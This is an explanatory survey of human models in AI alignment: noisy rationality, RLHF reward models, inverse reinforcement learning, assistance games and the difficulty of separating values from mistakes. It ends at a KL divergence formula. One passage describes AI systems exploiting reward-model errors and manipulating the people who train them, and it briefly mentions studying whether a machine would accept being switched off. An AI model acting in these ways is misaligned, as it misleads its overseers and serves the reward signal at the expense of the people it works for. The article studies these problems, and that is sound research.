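# Human models in AI alignment and the risk of optimising against them

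## What is a human model, and what do AI systems use it for?

A human model is any representation that a system uses to interpret, predict or stand in for a person. Engineers write some human models down as equations, while others form inside a neural network during training without anyone ever stating them. Human models matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because people find it hard to write their wants directly into a machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, which seems reasonable, but the robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Researchers therefore often have the machine estimate the goal from what people do, what they correct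 and which of two results they prefer. To infer a goal from behaviour, the machine needs an assumption about how people's goals produce their behaviour, and that assumption is a human model.

AI systems use human models in three ways. First, they infer people's preferences from their behaviour. When a listener skips a song after ten seconds, a music service marks it as one she dislikes. This assumes that listeners skip what they dislike, and the inference is wrong if she had simply reached her stop and wanted silence. Second, they predict what people will do in order to plan their own actions. A self-driving car about to merge into a full lane has to estimate whether the driver behind the gap will brake or close it, because merging is a good action only if he brakes. Third, they use human models in place of a person's judgement where asking the person would take too long or cost too much.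 A company that trains a chatbot needs far more draft replies graded than its staff could read, so it trains a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer, to grade them. A simulated user similarly replaces the person in a conversation. Developers testing an airline's booking assistant, for example, can have a language model act as a customer who has missed a connection.

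The same mathematical object can be used for both interpretation and prediction. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes it as a rule that gives the probability of each action, for each thing a person might want and each situation she might be in. A system can predict actions by holding the wants fixed, or interpret actions by finding the wants that would make them most likely. Models that stand in for people raise a separate difficulty, because the person is no longer involved. If a car predicts that a driver will brake and she doesn't, the error becomes clear within a second, though perhaps too late to prevent harm. When a reward model grades a reply wrongly, the people whose judgment it replaces may never see the reply.

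### Noisy rationality

The vocabulary used here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe this process as a loop in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The agent is in a state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, which leads with some probability to a new state, and receives a reward for that step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the agent tries to maximise the total reward along its trajectories, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

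The same terms apply to a person at a lunch counter. Her state includes what is on the counter and how hungry she is. Her actions are the dishes she could take, and her policy is her habit of taking cake on most days and salad on the others. Her reward function is a numerical score of how much she wants each dish. Engineers can read a machine's reward function in its code, but a person's is hidden and may not exist in such a well-defined form. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) state that people have a latent reward function that shapes their preferences, or that this is at least a reasonable modelling assumption.

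If people always took the best option, each choice would be a hard fact about their reward function. They don't, and the usual way to allow for this is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, according to the formula

P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every available option b. The exponentials keep each probability above zero, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines it as any value from 0 upwards. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so her choices carry no information about what she wants. As β grows she picks the best option more often, and in the limit she always picks it. Only differences in reward affect the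 probabilities, so adding ten points to every dish doesn't change them. When a choice has long-run consequences, researchers replace r(a) with the total reward the person can expect after the action.

With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The preference training of language models, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses it. People compare pairs of outputs, for a chatbot typically two replies to the same question. The reward model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts its network until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these scores, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that engineers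 fit the scores to comparisons but then use them as a target for training, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies.

Suppose a person picks cake over salad 70% of the time. The odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 0.85. Rearranging the two-option formula gives β × (r(cake) − r(salad)) = 0.85. If β = 1, the inferred gap in reward is 0.85. If β = 0.5, the gap is 1.69, which describes someone whose preference for cake is twice as strong but who chooses half as reliably. Both descriptions predict cake 70% of the time, and observing more choices between the two would only give a more precise estimate of that percentage. Pitis (2026) states in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, in general, choice data fix only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. A claim about the right value of β therefore has no meaning until someone fixes that scale.

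The ambiguity is harmless if the same β applies to every choice, because changing β then scales every reward gap by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the dishes unchanged. It becomes a problem when a system compares people. For example, a kitchen might be able to serve only one dish and try to maximise the summed rewards of two diners, one of whom picks cake 70% of the time while the other picks salad 70% of the time. If both have β = 1, the dishes tie. But the same lunch records are also consistent with the salad eater being more distracted at the counter, with β = 0.5. Her reward gap is then 1.69 against his 0.85, and the kitchen should serve salad.

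Horter and colleagues report that RLHF developers typically treat β as a fixed constant, as though every annotator were equally reliable on every question. Their method gives each comparison a separate β. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped the annotator's choice, and the higher the estimate, the closer β is to zero. When β is near zero, the formula gives each answer about a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the gap in reward, so the comparison hardly changes the reward model. On two datasets built to elicit biases, models trained this way chose the biased answer less often than models trained without the adjustment. However, the biased annotators were artificial, and by default Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The formula also limits the method, because a low β marks a choice as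 uninformative, and no β of zero or above can represent a person who reliably picks what is worse for her.

### From choice theory to reward-rational choice

The formula predates the AI systems that use it. A Decision Science News account of the psychologist Duncan Luce's work traces it to his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* and the ratio rule that follows from the axiom he proposed there. Under this rule, every option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. If the strength of option a is exp(β r(a)), the ratio rule becomes noisy rationality.

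Luce's axiom holds that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis shows that the exponential form follows if we also assume that these odds depend only on the difference between the two options' rewards, and that better options are always more likely. Under the axiom, the odds of cake against soup must equal the odds of cake against salad multiplied by the odds of salad against soup. The differences in reward add while the odds multiply, and the only increasing function that turns sums into products is an exponential. This argument needs at least three options, so the axiom does not force the exponential form in the pairwise comparisons of RLHF, where the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve is a further assumption.

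Luce wanted to describe human choice, whereas Pitis uses such axioms to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose. His derivation shows which assumptions the formula depends on, but it is not evidence that people's choices follow the formula. Hong and colleagues list systematic biases, including short-sightedness and optimism, that are evidence against describing people as noisily rational.

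The axiom also has an odd consequence when options are similar. Adding a second, nearly identical salad lowers the formula's probability of cake from 70% to 54%, although the diner has no new reason to skip it. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Pitis applies it to a language model that chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase one another. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply about 9%. A known remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar options and applies the formula first to the groups and then within each. This matters for human models because someone has to decide what counts as an option before any choice can serve as evidence.

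Inverse reinforcement learning turned the choice rule into a method for learning goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the inverse problem of finding the reward function that observed behaviour optimises. They assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount, Ng and Russell's method computed the constraints that a reward function must satisfy for the observed behaviour to be the best available. Many reward functions usually satisfy these constraints, so the method also needed a rule of thumb to select one. Under the assumption of strict optimality, a single mistake by the demonstrator can also rule out the true reward function.

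Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, replaced the perfect expert with a noisy one, who selects actions or whole trajectories with a probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Ziebart's version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, describes a demonstrator who maximises reward while randomising as much as possible, which Hong and colleagues identify as equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. With a noisy expert, an action that is not the best one under a reward function makes that function less probable but does not rule it out. In the lunch counter example, suppose that β = 1 and the system starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the diner prefers cake by 0.85 or that she prefers salad by 0.85. One lunch with cake raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 70%. Three in a row raise it to 93%, and a salad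 on the fourth day would lower it to 84%.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrations, often without meaning to, and that noisy rationality can cover most of them. They call a behaviour a reward-rational choice if one can treat it as an approximately rational pick from a set of options. To apply the formula, an engineer specifies which options the person could have taken and what each option means in terms of the machine's behaviour. The second step, which they call grounding, is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories, and a push or a sentence is not one.

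| What the person does | Options she chose from | What the system takes her to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on display | The one she picked, over the other |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | Her trajectory, over all the rest |
| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Every push she could have given | The path as her push bends it, over the paths that other pushes would give |
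| Switches the robot off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Standing still from that moment, over carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Trajectories that fit her words, over those that fit other instructions |

What a system infers from a person's choice depends heavily on the options it assumes she had. For example, a robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay put could have told it to, and if the system counts that instruction among her options, her choice of a different one is evidence against standing still. A robot can also infer what people want from the state of a room. If a clean carpet lies across the shortest route to a door, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

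Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the engineer will guess wrong about which demonstrations or pushes the person could have given, since nobody shows her a list of them. Under the table's definitions, someone who lets a robot carry on because she never noticed the switch has endorsed whatever the robot was doing. They also warn that if the human model is misspecified, adaptation could leave the robot with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

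A shared rule lets a system combine evidence from different kinds of behaviour. If the behaviours are independent of each other given the reward function, the system multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. The β values act as weights, so if an engineer sets β too high for corrections and too low for comparisons, the system will give more weight to a careless shove than to a considered judgement. In the experiments of Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same framework, reports a similar pattern. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible reward functions most, because a single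 demonstration outranks many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank trajectories that no expert would demonstrate.

### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person who acts as if the machine were not there. In an assistance game, the human and the machine both act, and they share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this setting under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The formal definition consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the probability of each next state given both players' actions, a set of possible reward functions, a starting distribution over states and reward functions (known to both players), and a discount factor for later rewards. At every step, both players act and each observes the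 other's action. The machine's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and it learns what that reward consists of along the way. For example, a robot that watches its owner reach for coffee each morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows a consequence of this definition for human models. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one. Suppose θ = 0.52, so that she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acted as though alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. Suppose also that the robot assumes she acts as though alone, and that it starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. If she makes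 two paperclips, it concludes that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. Everything they make is then worth 47.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own turn but gains her more than 3 overall.

A person who understands how the machine interprets her actions has good reason to act differently than if she were simply doing her task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert demonstration in order to teach. The machine then has to interpret their actions as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how the machine should update its beliefs after an action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that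 action was under each possible goal. For example, choosing one paperclip and one staple indicates indifference if the person is working alone, but gives less precise information about her preferences if she is teaching. A machine that plans several steps ahead needs the human's policy both to learn from what she has done and to predict how she would respond if it asked a question, waited or went ahead.

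For a long time, researchers could compute good strategies only for toy versions of assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used about ten possible reward functions or fewer, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with roughly 10^400 possible reward functions, though it simplifies the human by assuming that her actions depend only on the current state and her goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which both players learn and the hidden preferences may change from round to round. It measures success against the best pair of strategies in hindsight. Other work uses a simplified assistance game, the off-switch game, to study whether the machine would let a person turn it off.

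### Human models that nobody wrote down

The human models described so far all use equations that somebody chose. A language model, which is a network that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, contains no such equation for people. But people wrote much of that text, and what a writer puts next depends on what she knows, wants and mistakenly believes. A network that predicts complaint letters well must have captured, in some form, what annoys customers and what they tend to ask for. Its human model is implicit, meaning that its weights encode regularities of human behaviour that no engineer specified.

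Human errors that appear in language models are one sign of this. The Linda problem demonstrates one such error in people. They read about an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second answer, which cannot be more probable than the first. Horter and colleagues cite several studies in which language models take on human cognitive biases, some during pretraining on text and others during later finetuning. People use mental shortcuts when time and attention are short. A network does not face those limits in the same way, so its biases more likely come from the human data than from a need to save effort. This evidence is indirect, and it supports only the modest claim that patterns of human judgement carry over into the network's answers. It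 does not show whether the network also holds and uses a separate representation of a particular person.

A reward model combines an explicit human model with an implicit one. The explicit part is the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices and which anyone can inspect and dispute. The implicit part is the network that produces the scores. If raters tend to favour replies that sound confident, training will push the network to score those replies higher, but this preference won't be written anywhere in the code.

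Engineers cannot find an implicit model's errors by inspecting an equation, so they have to test for them. For example, the bias detector of Horter and colleagues is a general-purpose language model that receives two answers and picks the more biased one, which puts an implicit model of human error to explicit use. Its reliability varied from one bias to another, and for some biases it systematically picked the less biased answer. Horter and colleagues identified these biases by checking the detector against twenty labelled examples of each bias, and then reversed the sign of its scores where necessary. They could do this because the datasets included a known right answer for every question, which is not available for most human preferences.

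An AI system that optimises hard against a human model, explicit or implicit, can go wrong in two ways. It can exploit the model, scoring well through the model's errors without serving the real person. A chatbot does this if its padded replies earn high marks from the reward model but bore everyone who reads them. It can also influence the person, scoring well by changing what she believes, wants or says. Even a perfectly accurate human model doesn't prevent this, because accuracy makes her easier to influence. Kaufmann and colleagues mention closely related problems in the debate over RLHF: agents that learn to exploit errors in human judgement, and agents with an incentive to manipulate the people who teach them.

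## Can a system tell a person's values from the person's mistakes?

Noisy rationality allows only for random mistakes, which average out as a system sees more choices, but many human mistakes are systematic. A chess player who tends to forget about bishops will repeatedly lose her queen to one, and a system that treats each loss as a considered choice will infer that she doesn't much value her queen. To avoid this, the system has to distinguish moves that show what she wants from moves where she overlooked something.

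In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty by imagining a system with unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The system must find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because real systems have far less to work with, and he considered it wide open. Asking the chess player whether she meant to lose her queen would not help, because the table already contains her answer and the system would still need to know whether it was honest and well informed.

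A system with this table can predict the player perfectly, but if it plays as she would, it loses the queen too. To do better on her behalf, it must know which of her moves were mistakes. Engineers normally judge a model by how accurately it predicts, and this doesn't test whether it can identify mistakes, because an accurate model predicts her mistakes along with her good moves. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He accepts that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people are roughly rational and a simple error model is good enough, but he doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

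### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. Her policy is π = p(R). The system is given π and has to recover p and R.

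The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Here are five explanations for why the chess player loses her queen and then the game.

| What she wants | How she plans |
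|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, but she overlooks some threats |
| To make exactly the moves she makes, which score 1 while all others score 0 | Perfectly: she always takes the highest-scoring move |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes, which score −1 while all others score 0 | Perfectly backwards: she always takes the lowest-scoring move |
| Nothing, since every move scores 0 | She would make these moves whatever she wanted |
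| To lose | Backwards: she plans for winning, as well and as badly as in the first row |

Each explanation predicts the same move in every position she could face, so a rematch, a stronger opponent or a cash prize for winning would not show which one is right. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing that matters, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that watching a person in more environments does not necessarily help when the person's rationality is unknown.

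The possible loss of reward is large. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, show that whatever the system does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Only the first row of the table sounds natural, so one might expect it to be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

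In the sensible explanation, she wants to win but overlooks threats. Applying this explanation's planner to its reward function produces her policy, so a program for the explanation becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction. The same is true of every other explanation, so no explanation's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The perfect maximiser in the second row comes very close to this minimum, because its program contains only the policy, a line that scores 1 for whatever the policy does, and a line that picks the highest score.

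The sensible explanation must also specify that moving the queen was an error, how serious the error was, and which of her thousands of other moves were errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no short procedure can extract these judgements from the policy, partly because people disagree about them. They cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This part of the case is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proved.

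The opposite reward function would be a problem even if that conjecture were false. Changing "wants to win and plans fairly well" into "wants to lose and plans backwards" takes two minus signs. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple, and a system that adopted the opposite would help her lose.

One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation, but only if she already knew what that explanation was. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as negation, are short. They also consider counting a program's running time along with its length, but simplicity still does not single out the sensible explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally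 complex would exclude the three explanations in the middle of the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other artificial explanations to pass this test.

The theorem applies to a system that assumes nothing about people except that simpler explanations of their behaviour are more likely. Yet people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Methods that infer goals from imperfect behaviour differ mainly in which of these assumptions they build in.

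### Assuming particular biases

A designer can write a known bias into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to rewards that are close. In their model, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. A month ahead, $110 on day 31 counts for $3.44 and $100 on day 30 for $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, but she changes her mind when day 30 comes and takes the $100.

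In one example, a woman called Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café when she set out and did not foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her own weakness, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The system calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and noise are, given the observed path.

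In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% judged that she preferred the café. The researchers present this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. In another experiment, participants who knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge explained her path by temptation less often than by false beliefs, such as not knowing about the closer branch, or by a simple preference for one branch.

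The same approach can handle failed plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who search for a while, act and then plan again. A system using this model can infer a goal that the person never reaches. The chess player, for example, could have wanted to win but stopped looking ahead too soon.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and misses the deadline anyway. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student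 enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

A system can misread the values of a person who is acting sensibly and without bias. Steinhardt and Evans point out that it can be wrong about what she knows, which actions are open to her and what she is planning over the long term. If a commuter takes the slow bus because she has heard that the trains are cancelled, a system that has no record of the cancellation could infer that she enjoys slow buses. If a student spends every evening for a month memorising anatomy, a system could infer that she enjoys memorising, unless its model includes her hope of becoming a surgeon in ten years.

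Long-term plans are a particular problem because most systems have data on only a short stretch of a person's life. In a note introducing the essay, Rohin Shah says this problem would disappear if the system had the person's entire policy. Longer records can therefore reduce the problem, but not the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which remains even with the entire policy.

### Learning the biases from data

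Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who consistently does the opposite of what she wants, so they also assumed either that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that she plans almost optimally.

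Shah and colleagues tested both versions on twelve simulated demonstrators in small grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The demonstrators included a perfect planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, two planners who misjudged the risk of slipping, and a noisy version of each. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrators' planning, and the system then inferred a reward function. The researchers calculated how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. They also measured how often each method predicted a demonstrator's next move after the grid's walls changed.

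| How the system interprets the demonstrations | Reward earned, average of all twelve | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning, exact calculation | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Assumes perfect planning, neural network | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes noisy rationality, neural network | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner, knowing what people wanted in some tasks | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
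| Learns the planner, starting from a near-perfect one | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns the planner from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but only if the system also had one of the two further assumptions. Without them it recovered almost nothing, as the theorem suggests. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner and the system correctly assumed this, replacing the exact calculation with a neural network still lost about eleven percentage points. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages suggest a more limited conclusion, because the exact calculation did well only when its assumption was roughly right. For a noisily rational demonstrator, it earned 8.7% of the possible reward.

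The last column supports Christiano's claim that accurate prediction is the wrong test. The method that learned from scratch predicted the perfect planner's moves best but inferred a nearly worthless reward function. The exact calculation recovered nearly all of the reward but predicted the moves worst, although its low prediction score may partly reflect squares where several moves were equally good. A developer who chose between these methods by checking their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring the reward. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people probably plan less consistently across tasks than these programs did.

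### When mistakes carry information

If a system knows how a person tends to make mistakes, it can learn more about her values from those mistakes than from perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of two drivers in the same traffic. The rational driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, because one manoeuvre is best in either case. The short-sighted driver merges and stays in lane if she prefers low speeds, but starts to overtake on the right if she prefers high ones. Similarly, a perfectly rational diner who always takes cake reveals only that she likes cake best, while one who takes it 70% of the time also reveals something about how strongly she prefers it.

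Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in twenty small, randomly generated environments, and told the system the exact kind and strength of each person's irrationality. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds had at least one strength at which the system inferred the reward function better than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias that made people weigh gains and losses unevenly. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

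The benefit depends on having the right model. When the system treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was better than assuming noisy rationality, which suggests a rough psychological theory could be useful.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because scoring an inferred reward function requires knowing the true one. With a real person, the experimenter would have to infer the true function herself, using her own assumptions about that person's biases, and she could not tell from the experiment whether those assumptions were wrong.

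### People who are still learning what they like

Some choices are experiments, rather than mistakes or expressions of a settled preference. A diner who orders fish for the first time may be finding out whether she likes it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and the player has to balance trying new machines against returning to ones that have paid out.

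The machines are like four restaurants, each with a fixed probability of serving a good meal. On each of 50 evenings, the diner asks for a restaurant, the robot decides where to book, and she eats there. The robot sees her requests but never learns whether she enjoyed the meal.

If the diner already knows her favourite and sometimes asks for another restaurant at random, the robot can book whichever one she has requested most often. Its expected total loss then stays finite however long they continue. With a diner who is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. If she has one familiar restaurant and one new one, and always asks for the one that seems better so far, a single bad meal at the new place can put her off it. The robot copies her, so she never has the second meal that might have changed her mind. A better robot sends her to every restaurant at longer and longer intervals,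 and otherwise books her most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot eventually settles on the best restaurant, as long as she asks most often for the one that has served her best on average.

A poor learner can be easy to help. One simple strategy is to return to a restaurant after a good meal and pick another at random after a bad one. On her own, a diner who does this will never stop going to bad restaurants. But the robot can infer from each request whether her last meal was good, so it can choose as well as if it had observed the quality of her meals directly. In simulations, the pair had an average of 3.5 fewer good meals over the 50 evenings than they would have had by always going to the best restaurant, compared with 3.2 fewer for the best strategy without assistance.

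The robot needs to know how the diner learns. One simulated diner usually asked for the restaurant with the best record so far and occasionally tried one at random. A robot trained for her strategy got her 2.1 more good meals than she got without help. Robots trained for four other learning strategies got her between 0.1 and 2.2 fewer than she got without help, and a robot that assumed she already knew her tastes got her almost 4 fewer. A wrong model can still help, since the robot trained for this diner also benefited the other three learners whose strategies left room for improvement, though less than robots trained for them did. The diners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues list realistic human strategies as future work.

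The 2026 paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what a system can infer by watching a learner without acting itself. Some results concern no-regret learners, whose average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. When there is only one situation, the observer can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one. If it acted on these guesses, its total loss would exceed the learner's by at most 1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

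No method is guaranteed to learn all of a no-regret learner's preferences. Someone who orders cake every day may like nothing else, or may like every dish equally, and she has no regrets in either case. The difference matters when the cake runs out and the system has to choose another dish for her.

The observer can learn more from a noisily rational learner whose estimates of her own rewards gradually become accurate. To estimate her rewards, it counts how often she takes each action and works backwards through the formula for noisy rationality. If her accumulated error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so its average error per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee requires the observer to know her rationality parameter β and the learner to have tried every action at least once. It weakens if she takes some actions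 very rarely. The paper acknowledges that a perfectly noisily rational person would need to know exactly how good each action is, which real people with limited time and attention do not.

### What data can narrow and what someone has to assume

Once a designer has specified a range of possible planners, data can greatly narrow the choice among them. Observing more trips past the doughnut shop can help distinguish temptation from ignorance of a closer branch, and years of records can reveal a plan that a month of records would not.

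A system cannot learn from data that people tend to pursue what they want rather than its opposite, so it has to assume this. Shah and colleagues needed some form of the assumption, either that people plan near-optimally or that the system knows what they wanted in some tasks. Few people would object to it, but it is much harder to agree on which departures from perfect planning count as mistakes. The model of Evans and colleagues treats the preference Alice has at a distance from the doughnuts as her real one and their pull when she is nearby as a bias. Someone else could say that she has a real taste for doughnuts whenever she is close to them. The two descriptions can predict exactly the same behaviour, but a helpful system would steer her around the shop under the first and leave her alone under the second.

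Evidence about what happens inside a person's head might narrow the options further. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that only four tens can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, which make four tens unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has four tens. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could tell them apart, but we would first have to establish which parts of it represented the cards, Bob's behaviour and winning. Doing that for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

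A system could also ask people which of their actions were mistakes, but their answers vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a survey in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. A designer who relies on such judgements still has to decide whose to use, and which to accept when one person's answers conflict. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science might settle what a person really wants, but is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

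## How badly does a slightly wrong human model distort the inferred preferences?

Suppose a diner prefers salad to cake by 0.65 units of utility, but the cake is beside the till and she has a habit of reaching for it. The habit makes her choose as if cake had 1.5 more units of utility, although she doesn't enjoy it any more. She therefore chooses as if she preferred cake by 1.5 − 0.65 = 0.85, and takes it on 70% of days. A system that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and ignores habits would infer that she prefers cake by 0.85, when she actually prefers salad.

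More data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 lunches, its 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.42 to 1.28 in favour of cake, and after 10,000 it is 0.81 to 0.89. The true gap, 0.65 in favour of salad, lies outside both intervals.

A weaker habit that added only 0.1 to the pull of cake would do less damage. The system would infer a preference for salad of 0.55, which is slightly wrong, but it would still put the right dish on her tray. Researchers disagree about whether small errors in a human model usually have such small effects.

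### Two theorems about small errors

To study this, Hong and colleagues needed a measure of how wrong a human model is. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the person's real choice probabilities, p, with the probabilities q that the model gives for someone with her true preferences:

D = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

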